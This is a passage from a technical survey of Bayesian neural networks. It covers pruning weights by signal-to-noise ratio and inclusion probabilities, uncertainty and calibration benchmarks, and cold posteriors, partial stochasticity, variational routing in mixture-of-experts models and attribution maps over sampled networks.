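Halving a width that is already small takes about one extra bit, so training makes a weight precise only where the better fit justifies the extra bits. When a weight's width is as large as its mean, a random draw has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Setting such a weight to zero seems unlikely to do much harm.

Graves turned this into a pruning rule in 2011. Deo, Sisson and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Bayesian Neural Networks via pruned MCMC sampling*, describe the rule as removing weights with a high probability density at zero, and say that it reduced speech recognition performance by less than 3%. Graves removed at most 11% of the weights. For a Gaussian, the density at zero divided by the density at the peak is $\exp(-\tfrac12\mu^2/\sigma^2)$, so ranking weights by this relative density gives the same order as ranking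 them by signal-to-noise ratio.

Blundell and colleagues went much further, with a network 20 times larger than his. It had two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units and classified the MNIST digits. After training it with Bayes by Backprop, they deleted the weights with the lowest ratios and tested what was left on 10,000 images:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
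| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24% | 124 |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24% | 124 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% | 124 |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% | 129 |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% | 139 |

The histogram of the ratios had two peaks, and the cutoff for removing 75% of the weights fell between them. Errors began to rise only when pruning reached the upper peak. Blundell and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratio is related to performance.

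The table is good evidence that most of these weights were dispensable. It is weaker evidence that the widths show which weights matter, because they did not try deleting weights in any other order, such as by size or at random. Their prior also made the result more likely. It mixed a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one, both centred on zero, and in the settings they tried the narrow one had a width between 0.0003 and 0.0025. An unneeded weight can end up with a very narrow distribution at zero under such a prior, whereas unneeded weights had wide distributions under the standard Gaussian prior that Xiao and colleagues used. The width alone could therefore mean opposite things in the two networks, but an unneeded weight has a low ratio in both because its mean is close to zero.

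### The same ranking without a distribution

Let $L(w)$ be the training loss in nats, summed over all the examples and including the penalty from the prior. Let $H$ be its matrix of second derivatives at the trained weights $\hat w$. If $\hat w$ is a minimum and the loss is quadratic nearby, then

$$L(\hat w+\delta)\approx L(\hat w)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

Deleting weight $i$ and leaving the others alone means $\delta_i=-\hat w_i$, with every other entry zero, so the loss rises by $\tfrac12H_{ii}\hat w_i^2$. In the same setting, the mean-field width is $\sigma_i=1/\sqrt{H_{ii}}$, as the Gaussian example in the theory of approximations showed. Hence

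$$\Delta L_i=\tfrac12H_{ii}\hat w_i^2=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\hat w_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 .$$

Deleting weight A raises the loss by 2 nats, and deleting weight B raises it by 18. When these assumptions hold, the ratio of a weight's size to its width ranks single deletions correctly, unlike size alone.

Computing $\tfrac12H_{ii}\hat w_i^2$ requires only a point estimate and the curvature of the loss. LeCun, Denker and Solla proposed this quantity in 1990 as the "saliency" of a weight in their method, Optimal Brain Damage. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) describes that method and its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, as second-order estimates of how much the loss rises when a parameter is removed.

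This undercuts the statement by Mullachery and colleagues that such insights are unique to Bayesian networks. The stored values alone don't contain the curvature, as they say, but anyone who has the network and its training data can estimate it, and for this purpose the widths add no further information. Variational training does have the practical advantage of producing the widths as it goes along. Each width also reflects the average curvature over the region the distribution covers, which may be more reliable than the curvature at one point. Neither approach is safe for large changes to a weight, though. Deleting B moves it by six of its own widths, and a quadratic that fits near the peak could be badly wrong that far out.

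Optimal Brain Surgeon differs in letting the remaining weights adjust after each deletion. The loss then rises by only

$$\frac{\hat w_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}},$$

and $[H^{-1}]_{ii}$ is the marginal variance from the full Laplace approximation. Each of the two kinds of width therefore has its own pruning rule. Take the earlier pair of weights with marginal widths of 1, mean-field widths of 0.31 and a correlation of −0.95, and let both means be 1. Deleting one of them costs 5.1 nats if the other stays where it is, and 0.5 nats if the other can adjust.

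The ratio also has an advantage over size. Rescaling a ReLU unit can change an outgoing weight from 3 to 0.3 without changing the network's function, and pruning by size might then delete a weight it would otherwise have kept. A ratio based on the curvature of the data loss stays the same, because the curvature changes by exactly the amount needed to cancel the rescaling.

People who prune language models already use something very close to this ratio. Retraining these models is too expensive for most users, so they rely on cheap scores that they can compute after training. One method that *Effective Model Pruning* describes, Wanda, multiplies the absolute value of each weight by a norm of the activations it acts on. Consider one output of a linear layer, $y=\sum_j w_jx_j$, with noise of variance 1. The curvature with respect to $w_j$ is $\sum_n x_{n,j}^2$, where $n$ runs over the examples.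 Ignoring the prior, the mean-field width is one over the square root of this sum, so

$$\frac{|w_j|}{\sigma_j}=|w_j|\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_n x_{n,j}^2}.$$

With the usual Euclidean norm, this is Wanda's score. The one-weight linear model had a mean of 2, a width of 0.1 and squared inputs that summed to 99, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 20 and its Wanda score is 19.9. The difference comes from the prior.

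### Comparisons with pruning by size

Whether widths improve on size in practice is a matter for experiment. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ran the comparison that Blundell and colleagues left out. They trained mean-field versions of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10: two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG11, and a small vision transformer, ViT-tiny. After each round of training they deleted a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. Twenty rounds left about 1.2% of the weights. They repeated the whole procedure with three scores for choosing which weights to delete:

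$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma},\qquad |\mu|,\qquad \sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The last of these, the square score, is higher for wider distributions, so a weight can be kept because its distribution is wide. If one must be deleted from weight B ($0.3\pm0.05$) and a weight of $0.05\pm0.5$, pruning by ratio or by size deletes the second, while pruning by the square score deletes B.

On VGG11, Kuhn and colleagues found no discernible difference between the scores, and pruning up to 90% of the weights did not reduce accuracy. On ResNet-18, pruning by ratio and by size gave similar results, with accuracy falling gradually. The square score did worse once more than 98% of the weights were removed. On ViT-tiny, with pruning by ratio or by size, accuracy rose until half the weights were removed and fell only beyond 90%, but with the square score it fell steadily. The choice of score also had little effect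 on calibration, except for the square score on ViT-tiny.

They conclude that pruning should rely primarily on the size of the mean and secondarily on the width. The evidence for the secondary role is weak, since adding the width to the score made little visible difference. The failure of the square score does show that the widths differed in ViT-tiny, because with equal widths all three scores would rank the weights in the same order. It also suggests that a wide distribution is a bad reason to keep a weight, which fits Xiao and colleagues' pruning results with matched HMC widths.

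The experiment provides limited evidence about widths for three reasons. First, the training objective gave the KL term a tenth of its normal strength, so the widths are not ordinary mean-field widths. Second, the error bars come from repeated sampling of the weights, not repeated training, so small differences between the curves could be chance. Third, retraining can restore accuracy even when the deleted weights mattered. Accuracy after retraining indicates whether the remaining connections can learn the task, whereas Blundell and colleagues tested whether the trained network had depended on the deleted weights.

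Deo and colleagues used a Langevin method to sample networks, then pruned them, on small regression and classification problems and on rock samples from coral-reef drill cores. They report cutting network size by over 75% without losing performance, after a further round of sampling. Sampling can mix different orderings of the hidden units, a problem that variational fits mostly avoid. For the earlier pair of weights near 3 and −1, the ratios are 30 and 2 within one ordering. If the sampler visits both orderings equally, both ratios fall to 0.49, and pruning by ratio would probably delete both weights. A more accurate sample of the posterior could therefore make the pruning worse, unless the sampler stays in one ordering or the units are matched first.

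Researchers who have the widths do not always use them to find influential weights. In *Stochastic Weight Sharing for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2025) compress Bayesian versions of networks as large as ResNet-101 by making groups of weights share distributions. They exempt the weights that probably matter most from sharing, choosing them by the size of the mean (above 0.2, for instance) or by a gradient in the top 1%.

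### Learning which connections are present

Another line of work gives each weight an on-off switch. In Hubin and Storvik (2023), *Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks under Model and Parameter Uncertainty*, a weight is exactly zero when its switch is off and has a Gaussian prior when its switch is on. Fitting the model estimates each weight's inclusion probability, which is the posterior probability that its switch is on. The median probability model then keeps the weights whose inclusion probability is above 0.5.

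This looks easier to interpret than a width, since "this connection is present with probability 0.9" describes the network's structure. It also works well as a pruning rule. With hidden layers of 400 and 600 units, the median model kept 7.9% of the weights on MNIST and reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for an ordinary mean-field network with all its weights. On pictures of clothing, it kept 10.8% and reached 88.0%, compared with 88.6% for the full network. On a speech task, it kept 30.7% and slightly outperformed the full network, 92.5% to 91.7%.

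Hubin and Storvik also report that the Bayesian networks significantly outperformed ordinary networks pruned by size to the same sparsity. This comparison changes both the training method and the pruning rule. Training pushes the Bayesian networks' weights towards zero from the start, while the ordinary networks learned with all their weights and then lost most of them. Kuhn and colleagues tested the scores better by applying different ones to the same kind of Bayesian network. They found little difference between ratio and size.

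The inclusion probabilities depend heavily on the approximation. Hubin and Storvik fitted the same architecture to MNIST with independent switches, with fully correlated switches inside each layer, and with a cheaper version of those correlations. The average inclusion probabilities were:

| Switches within a layer | First layer | Second layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
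| Fully correlated | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Cheaper correlations | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The first layer looks the most dispensable with independent switches and the least dispensable with full correlations. The averages barely changed over ten runs of any one method, so repeating the fit would not have revealed this disagreement. Each fit estimated its own prior early in training, which may explain part of the difference. Hubin and Storvik warn that the independent version ignores how the probability of including one weight depends on which others are included. They also say that in most cases their approach does not aim at interpretable inference.

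An exact inclusion probability can mislead too. Suppose three connections are interchangeable, the data require at least one of them, and any combination with at least one switched on fits equally well. If each has a prior probability of 0.1 of being on, the posterior probability for each is

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.9^3}\approx0.37 .$$

All three fall below 0.5, so the median model deletes all of them, although it is certain that the network needs one.

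Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, try to make the surviving connections readable. They let every input connect directly to any layer, so the fitted network can skip unnecessary hidden units. They then draw only the active paths, which are unbroken chains of surviving weights from an input to an output. In one test, the label depended on $x_1+x_2$, while the inputs $x_3$ and $x_4$ were irrelevant. Their method kept exactly two of the 1,544 weights, one for each relevant input. A non-Bayesian network with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights (an L1 penalty) kept about eight.

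They also made $x_3$ increasingly similar to $x_1$. When $x_3$ was 90% $x_1$ and 10% independent noise, their networks included it in all ten runs, though the label did not depend on it. With an even mixture, the results varied with the approximation. The mean-field version left $x_3$ out every time, and a more flexible version included it every time. On a related task with squares and products of the inputs, the L1 network included $x_3$ in 60% of runs at the even mixture, so the mean-field version did have an advantage there. A Bayesian linear model on that task, at the 90% setting, selected $x_1$ in half the runs and $x_3$ in the other half. A reader who saw only one of those runs could easily take $x_3$ for a cause. (The linear model was right only about 56% of the time, as it could not represent the squares.)

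On MNIST, the more flexible version used about 890 of 1.3 million weights and reached 96.7% accuracy. A strong L1 penalty left about 1,090 weights and reached 90.6%, while a weaker one left 12,276 and reached 98.4%. Pruning by curvature, using a Laplace approximation, left 22,608 weights and reached 98.0%. Because both accuracy and the number of weights differ, most of these results do not show which method is better at a given size. On photographs of facial expressions, about 24 weights were enough for 58% accuracy, but the L1 network reached 64% with about 750, and a Bayesian network with a different sparse prior reached 68% with about 3,400.

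In the face network, every surviving weight connected one pixel directly to one expression, and several of the pixels connected to "happy" were around the mouth. A reader can interpret such a weight because its input and output both have a meaning, with no hidden unit between them. The inclusion probabilities helped find this small network, but an L1 penalty also left only direct connections on this task, though about thirty times as many.

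### Weights that survive pruning

Pruning comes closer than a plot of widths to showing which weights a network depends on, because it tests the effect of removing them. It does not explain what the remaining weights do. In the most heavily pruned network of Blundell and colleagues, the 48,000 remaining weights preserved nearly all of the original accuracy, but the experiment did not identify any that detect a loop or a vertical stroke.

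A weight can also have a role that average accuracy doesn't reveal. Removing 95% of the weights in that network added five mistakes per 10,000 images. If a few of the deleted weights were useful only for recognising an unusual way of writing 7, removing them would barely change the average. Someone interested in rare failures would need to test those cases separately.

Redundancy causes another difficulty, as the pair of correlated weights shows. Deleting either weight raises the loss by 0.5 nats if the other is free to adjust, but deleting both raises it by 20. After one is deleted, the other moves from 1 to 1.95, its marginal width shrinks from 1 to 0.31, and its signal-to-noise ratio rises from 1 to 6.2. Pruning in small steps, with retraining and fresh scores each time, should detect this change before the second weight is deleted. The surviving weight will then look essential and the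 deleted one useless, although the researcher could have deleted either.

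## Benchmarks: whether weight distributions make predictions more trustworthy

A distribution over weights could help people decide when to trust a network's answers, even if nobody can interpret its widths or tell which weights could be deleted. Sampling from it gives many networks that all fit the training data, and their disagreement about a new case is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Most of the experimental work on Bayesian neural networks concerns this use.

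### How disagreement becomes a measure of uncertainty

Suppose $M$ networks each predict a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the same input $x$, and that we have no reason to prefer one network to another. Under network $m$, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

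The first term is the average noise, and the second, the disagreement between the networks, is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose three networks predict 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, with noise variances of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11. The noise term is the average of those variances, 0.10, and the disagreement term is $(0.16+0+0.16)/3\approx0.107$. The total variance is 0.207, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.45. Roughly half of that variance comes from not knowing which network to trust. If the same networks predict 2.39, 2.40 and 2.41 at another input, the disagreement term falls to 0.00007, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is noise.

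For classification, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (even odds). If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 1 bit. The three networks' entropies average 0.65 bits, and the other 0.35 bits measure their disagreement. Three networks that all output 0.5 have the same average but no disagreement. A reader who sees 0.5 from a single network cannot tell which situation applies, and this is the main practical argument for using several networks.

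In their July 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling convention. For example, if the inputs leave out an important variable, every network may model the resulting scatter as noise, although measuring that variable would reduce the scatter.

Both calculations use only the outputs, so reordering a network's hidden units changes neither result.

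### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

To measure calibration, researchers commonly sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\big| ,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is $\tfrac12\times0.10+\tfrac12\times0=0.05$.

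A network can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, a network that assigns 50% probability to each class on every question in a balanced two-class test has a calibration error of zero. Calibration error also depends on how the predictions are grouped into bins, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy and the log-probability of the correct answers.

The other common test mixes familiar inputs with inputs of a kind the network never saw in training, and checks whether the unfamiliar ones get higher uncertainty scores. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

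Any Bayesian method should have to outperform temperature scaling, which takes little compute. Temperature scaling divides an ordinary trained network's logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities) by one number chosen on held-out data. With two classes, a logit of 3 means a probability of 95%, and dividing it by 2 reduces that to 82%. The most probable class never changes, so accuracy stays the same, and each weight keeps its single trained value.

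### What current comparisons find

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods under common protocols, using a 50-layer network on ImageNet and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. In one test, the network could refuse to answer when it was uncertain, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all refusal rates. The other columns give AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, labelled "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they don't. All values are averages of three runs.

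| Method | ImageNet: refusal | Near | Far | CIFAR-10: refusal | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Variational | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
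| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

On CIFAR-10, the variational network, the Laplace approximation and dropout did not beat the ordinary single network on any measure. On ImageNet, the variational network was slightly better than the single network at refusing to predict when it was likely to be wrong, but worse at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. The Laplace approximation showed the opposite pattern. Putting a distribution on the weights therefore did not guarantee better uncertainty estimates.

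Temperature scaling improved recognition of unfamiliar images in all four comparisons, although the gains on CIFAR-10 were small relative to the variation between runs. The improvement is possible because dividing logits by a constant may change which of two images has the higher entropy. The same effect probably explains temperature scaling's lower refusal score on ImageNet.

The deep ensemble was the most consistent of these methods. It had the best score in every CIFAR-10 column, but on ImageNet the Laplace approximation matched it on unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, while the ImageNet networks started from a standard set of trained weights and trained for only 20 more epochs. The members of the ImageNet ensemble were therefore probably more alike than independently trained networks would be.

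Summarising the networks' disagreement differently can also improve an uncertainty score, without any better knowledge of the weights. An ordinary ensemble averages the probabilities that its networks give to each class, whereas a credal wrapper keeps their range. The wrapper raised the AUROC for unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images from 0.901 to 0.918 (near) and from 0.928 to 0.952 (far).

Hofman and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. Epistemic uncertainty should suit this task, since it should be highest where more data would help. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, a variational network that chose examples by epistemic uncertainty averaged 31.6% accuracy over the rounds of labelling, while an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5%. Part of that gap may come from the variational network learning poorly from few labels. But the deep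 ensemble also did worse than the ordinary network with random choice, averaging 78.3% when it chose by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when it chose by total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that noise is high near the boundaries between classes, where a new label is informative. But on a dataset of handwritten letters, the variational network reached 95.5%, against 93.4% for random choice, so one dataset is not enough to rank the methods.

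The results of these tests don't include calibration errors. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles high for calibration, and variational networks, dropout and long-run sampling medium. Their ratings combine studies with different networks and datasets, and the evidence for ensembles comes mostly from benchmarks published in 2019 and 2020. They also cite work from 2020 to 2022 showing that the ensembles' advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that methods requiring less computation can recover much of the benefit. A fair comparison would give every method the same amount of computation, because training an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much as training one.

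Recalibrating a network with a temperature chosen on familiar data corrects its overall level of confidence on that data, but the network can still be confidently wrong when the data change. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat recalibration and uncertainty estimation as complementary methods that a user can combine.

### Equally good fits that predict differently

An ensemble helps when its members give different answers to new cases despite fitting the training data equally well. This can happen in a network with two ReLU units and no bias terms, trained on the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with $y=x$. The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights $u_1=v_1=1$ and fits the data alone. The second has incoming weight $u_2=-1$, so it is off for every positive input, and its outgoing weight $v_2$ can be 1 or −1 without affecting the fit. The squared weights have the same sum in both cases, so the two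 networks have the same posterior density under the usual Gaussian prior.

At $x=2$, both networks predict 2. At $x=-2$, the first unit is off and the second outputs 2, so one network predicts 2 and the other −2. Averaging them gives a prediction of 0 with a standard deviation of 2, which is reasonable because the data contain no negative inputs. The uncertainty about $v_2$ has no effect on the prediction at $x=2$ but completely determines it at $x=-2$, a difference that no single width for $v_2$ could express.

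Fisher and Marzouk studied such cases in networks with one hidden layer. They replaced the continuous prior on the inner weights with a list of 200,000 random candidates and kept a Gaussian prior on the output weights. For each candidate, fitting the output weights is Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution. The exact predictive distribution is then a mixture of 200,000 Gaussians, each weighted in proportion to how well its candidate explains the training data.

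With ten inputs, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably for some network sizes. With more inputs, and about as many training examples as hidden units, one candidate often dominated. Fisher and Marzouk suspected that a random list might miss the best weights, so they also constructed 1,000 candidates with identical training error. They did this partly by rotating the hidden outputs and partly by changing the inputs to switched-off ReLUs, which leaves the fit unchanged, as in the example above. The predictions at new inputs formed several separate peaks. These weight settings compute different functions, unlike settings that differ only in the order or scale of their units.

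This counts against approximations that describe only one peak, since they leave out some of the real uncertainty. It is also a problem for the exact posterior. When Fisher and Marzouk increased the number of training examples, inputs and hidden units in proportion, the variance of the predictive distribution built from these candidates grew. They conclude that the prior's influence on such a network may never fully disappear. Their experiments used small networks and artificial data, and they acknowledge that a continuous prior might fill the gaps between the peaks.

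### The case for averaging, and objections to it

In 2020, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued that deep ensembles succeed because they approximate Bayesian averaging. As Gillis and Trappenberg explain it, separate training runs end in different regions of good weights, and averaging over those regions approximates the predictive integral. A variational fit or a dropout network usually stays in one region, so it can approximate Bayesian averaging less well than an ensemble, even though it has an explicit distribution over the weights. Wilson and Izmailov also fitted a Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks, which closed much of the gap between single-region methods and ensembles.

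In the example with $v_2$, someone who keeps one network has to choose 2 or −2, even though the data favour neither. The data leave more such choices open when the network is more flexible.

One objection is that an ordinary ensemble isn't a sample from the posterior. It counts every training run equally, whereas Bayes' rule would weight each region of weight space by its posterior probability. Its inventors presented it as a non-Bayesian method. Researchers have since narrowed the gap by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior, but the result matches the exact posterior only under restrictive conditions.

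The ensemble's success shows that averaging different good networks helps, but not that posterior probabilities are the best weights for the average. There is evidence that a more exact posterior sometimes predicts worse, which makes the Bayesian explanation less convincing.

### Cold posteriors

Let $U(w)=-\ln p(D\mid w)-\ln p(w)$, so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(w)}$. A cold posterior replaces this with

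$$p_T(w\mid D)\ \propto\ e^{-U(w)/T},\qquad T<1 .$$

This $T$ acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the number in temperature scaling, which acts on one network's logits. Lowering $T$ concentrates the probability on the best-fitting weights, and as $T$ approaches zero only point estimates remain. For a Gaussian posterior, every width is multiplied by $\sqrt T$. In the one-weight linear model from earlier, $T=0.01$ reduces the width from 0.1 to 0.01 without any new data.

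If the prior, the likelihood and the computation were all correct, sharpening the posterior should not improve predictions on average. But according to Fisher and Marzouk, Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that sharpened posteriors predicted well, while the full posterior did systematically worse than a normally trained network. Researchers disagree about why.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the Gaussian prior and the networks' capacity. A prior that looks harmless for each weight can favour implausible functions, and a network with far more weights than it needs can represent more of them. This would fit Fisher and Marzouk's finding that large networks retain more of the prior's uncertainty than expected.

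Another explanation concerns the likelihood. Raising it to the power $1/T$ has the same effect as counting every example $1/T$ times, which could help if the labels are cleaner than the model assumes, for instance because annotators kept only the images they agreed on. Hofman and colleagues remark, when discussing their labelling experiments, that CIFAR-10 images have little inherent ambiguity.

Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the effect in their HMC samples and attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, the practice of training on shifted or mirrored copies of each image. The copies are not independent observations, so the standard likelihood may count them incorrectly. These explanations may all be partly right, and their relative importance probably differs between datasets.

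Whatever causes the effect, a user who picks $T$ to get the best predictions also rescales the widths, which then no longer describe how far the stated prior and data constrain the weights. Good predictions can therefore come from widths that don't match the model's own posterior. Kuhn and colleagues made a related change in their pruning study when they reduced the KL term to a tenth of its normal strength.

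### Making only some of the weights random

Other results suggest that most weights don't need a distribution. In 2020, Kristiadi and colleagues showed that giving a distribution to only the last layer's weights reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data.

In a two-class network without bias terms, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies every hidden output by 10, and therefore the logit too. A logit of 1 (a probability of 73%) becomes 10 (99.995%). The probability rises to near certainty only because the input moved away from the data. Suppose the output weights vary so that the original logit is $1\pm1$. The logit at the distant input is then $10\pm10$. About 16% of the sampled networks have a negative logit there and predict the other class, so the average probability is about 84%. Moving the input even further away hardly changes this average.

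Sharma and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 by proving, according to Fisher and Marzouk, that certain networks can approximate any conditional distribution of outputs as closely as desired even when only some of their weights are random. Like Farquhar and colleagues' proof for mean-field networks, this is only an existence result.

Experiments with random last layers have had mixed results. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 study in which dropout in the last layer clearly improved on a single network but gave only part of the benefit of full dropout or an ensemble. In Hofman and colleagues' tests, a variational last layer scored 0.708 on very unfamiliar ImageNet images, below the ordinary network's 0.779. A likely weakness is that the rest of the network is fixed. If it converts an unfamiliar image into numbers typical of a familiar one, no distribution over the last layer's weights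 will reveal the difference.

It is also unclear why a partly random network can match a fully random one. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* attributes this to removing symmetries, since fixing some weights prevents hidden units from swapping places. Fisher and Marzouk wonder whether fixing weights also removes solutions that make different predictions. If so, part of the apparent improvement would come from ignoring uncertainty in the full posterior.

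When making only the last layer random works, it is evidence that modelling uncertainty about the function is useful, and evidence against interpreting the weights individually. The modeller chooses which weights get a distribution, so a fixed weight in an earlier layer isn't one that the data have determined exactly. Deep ensembles produce useful disagreement without fitting a distribution's width to any weight. Choi and colleagues even found that widths grew as predictions became more certain. The performance of all these methods depends on how the outputs vary between sampled functions, and many different assignments of widths can produce the same variation.

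### Language models

Making all the weights random takes too many computing resources for most language models, so researchers look for a small part to make random. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) does this with the router in mixture-of-experts models. For each token (a word or part of one), the router scores every expert, and only the few experts with the highest scores process the token.

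They argue that a distribution over the router's weights is an indirect way to express doubt about which experts to use. Their main method puts the distribution on the scores:

1. The ordinary router computes its scores for a token.
2. A small extra network predicts a correction to those scores, and a covariance matrix that describes how uncertain they are and which experts' scores vary together.
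3. The method draws samples of the scores, converts each sample into probabilities and averages them.
4. The experts with the highest average probabilities process the token.

The uncertainty therefore differs from token to token, while the weights of the router and the experts have single values. Li and Wicker fine-tuned three models of 2.7 to 16 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about elementary science. Each cell below gives accuracy, then calibration error.

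| Routing method | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6%, 0.252 | 80.4%, 0.127 | 80.2%, 0.168 |
| Random choice of experts | 71.6%, 0.107 | 81.7%, 0.102 | 80.8%, 0.146 |
| Dropout on router weights | 73.4%, 0.037 | 79.8%, 0.064 | 79.4%, 0.103 |
| SWAG on router weights | 73.6%, 0.041 | 78.2%, 0.098 | 78.6%, 0.140 |
| Distribution over scores | 74.0%, 0.015 | 80.2%, 0.014 | 80.0%, 0.054 |

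The distribution over scores had the lowest calibration error of these methods on every model, lost almost no accuracy, and required about 1% more computation. On Granite, using dropout to create a distribution over the router's weights achieved much of the same improvement.

The comparison does not include ordinary temperature scaling of the model's answers. Li and Wicker's "Temp-Scale" method instead uses a fixed temperature to randomise the choice of experts, which is why it changes accuracy. The calibration error of 0.252 on Granite suggests severe overconfidence, and scaling the final logits by a single fitted temperature might have corrected much of it.

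Li and Wicker also tested whether the Granite model's uncertainty could distinguish familiar science questions from medical exam questions. The uncertainty of the router's scores gave an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.679 for the entropy of the ordinary router's probabilities. The gain is smaller for a user who can see the model's answers. In Li's earlier thesis, which reports the same two figures, the entropy of the ordinary model's final answer already gave 0.762. This rose to 0.853 with the distribution over scores, slightly better than the router's own uncertainty. The new router therefore made the entropy of the final answer a better signal, but examining the router's uncertainty gave no additional advantage on this task. On easy school science questions, which are much closer to the training set, the router's uncertainty scored 0.609, no better than the ordinary router's 0.612.

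When a language model writes freely, it can give the same answer in different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so disagreement between strings overstates the uncertainty. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. For free-form answers, semantic entropy samples several answers from one model, groups those that imply each other and computes the entropy over the groups. It can detect many invented answers without a distribution over weights, but it does not distinguish a lack of knowledge from a question with several good answers. An ensemble should help with that distinction. However, Gillis and Trappenberg cite work from 2025 which found that nominally independent ensemble members can become more alike as models grow, which reduces their disagreement.

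## Studies that carry weight uncertainty over to readable quantities

Disagreement between sampled networks can give a user reason to doubt a prediction, but it doesn't show which parts of the input the networks relied on. Researchers have connected uncertainty about weights to more readable quantities in two ways. Some run an explanation method on every sampled network and examine how much the explanations vary. Others build models whose parameters have a meaning before fitting, and put distributions on those parameters.

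In a linear model the two approaches coincide. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) takes the contribution of input $i$ to a prediction to be

$$w_i\,(x_i-\tilde x_i),$$

where $\tilde x$ is a reference input, such as zero. This is a scaled copy of the weight, so its width is the weight's width times the distance from the reference. In the one-weight model with $w=2\pm0.1$, an input of 3 contributes $6\pm0.3$ and an input of 30 contributes $60\pm3$.

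In a network with hidden units, a contribution depends on many weights, and its uncertainty can change from one input to the next. In the earlier two-unit network in which $v_2$ could be 1 or −1, the slope is certain at $x=2$, but at $x=-2$ even its sign is unknown.

### A map for every sampled network

An attribution map gives each part of an input a relevance score for one particular prediction. The usual methods calculate the scores in different ways:

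- The gradient method measures how fast the output changes as a pixel changes.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one, then multiplies by how far each pixel moved.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network. If a score of 6 came from two hidden units that contributed 4 and 2, they get relevances of 4 and 2, and each passes its share back in the same way.
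- Occlusion blanks out one patch of the input at a time and records how far the output falls.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to networks drawn from an approximate posterior and took percentiles of the resulting maps. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) generalised this to any attribution method. The method draws about 100 sets of weights, computes a map of the same input for each, and combines the maps pixel by pixel. The average map uses each pixel's mean score. The intersection uses the 5th percentile, so a pixel scores highly only if it does so in nearly all the maps. The union uses the 95th percentile, so a high score in a few maps is enough.

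Swapping hidden units changes neither the function nor the map, so the symmetries that make single weights hard to interpret cause no trouble here.

For example, four sampled networks might all give a three-pixel image the same score of 1. With so few samples, the lowest and highest values can stand in for the percentiles.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
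| Network B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Network C | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
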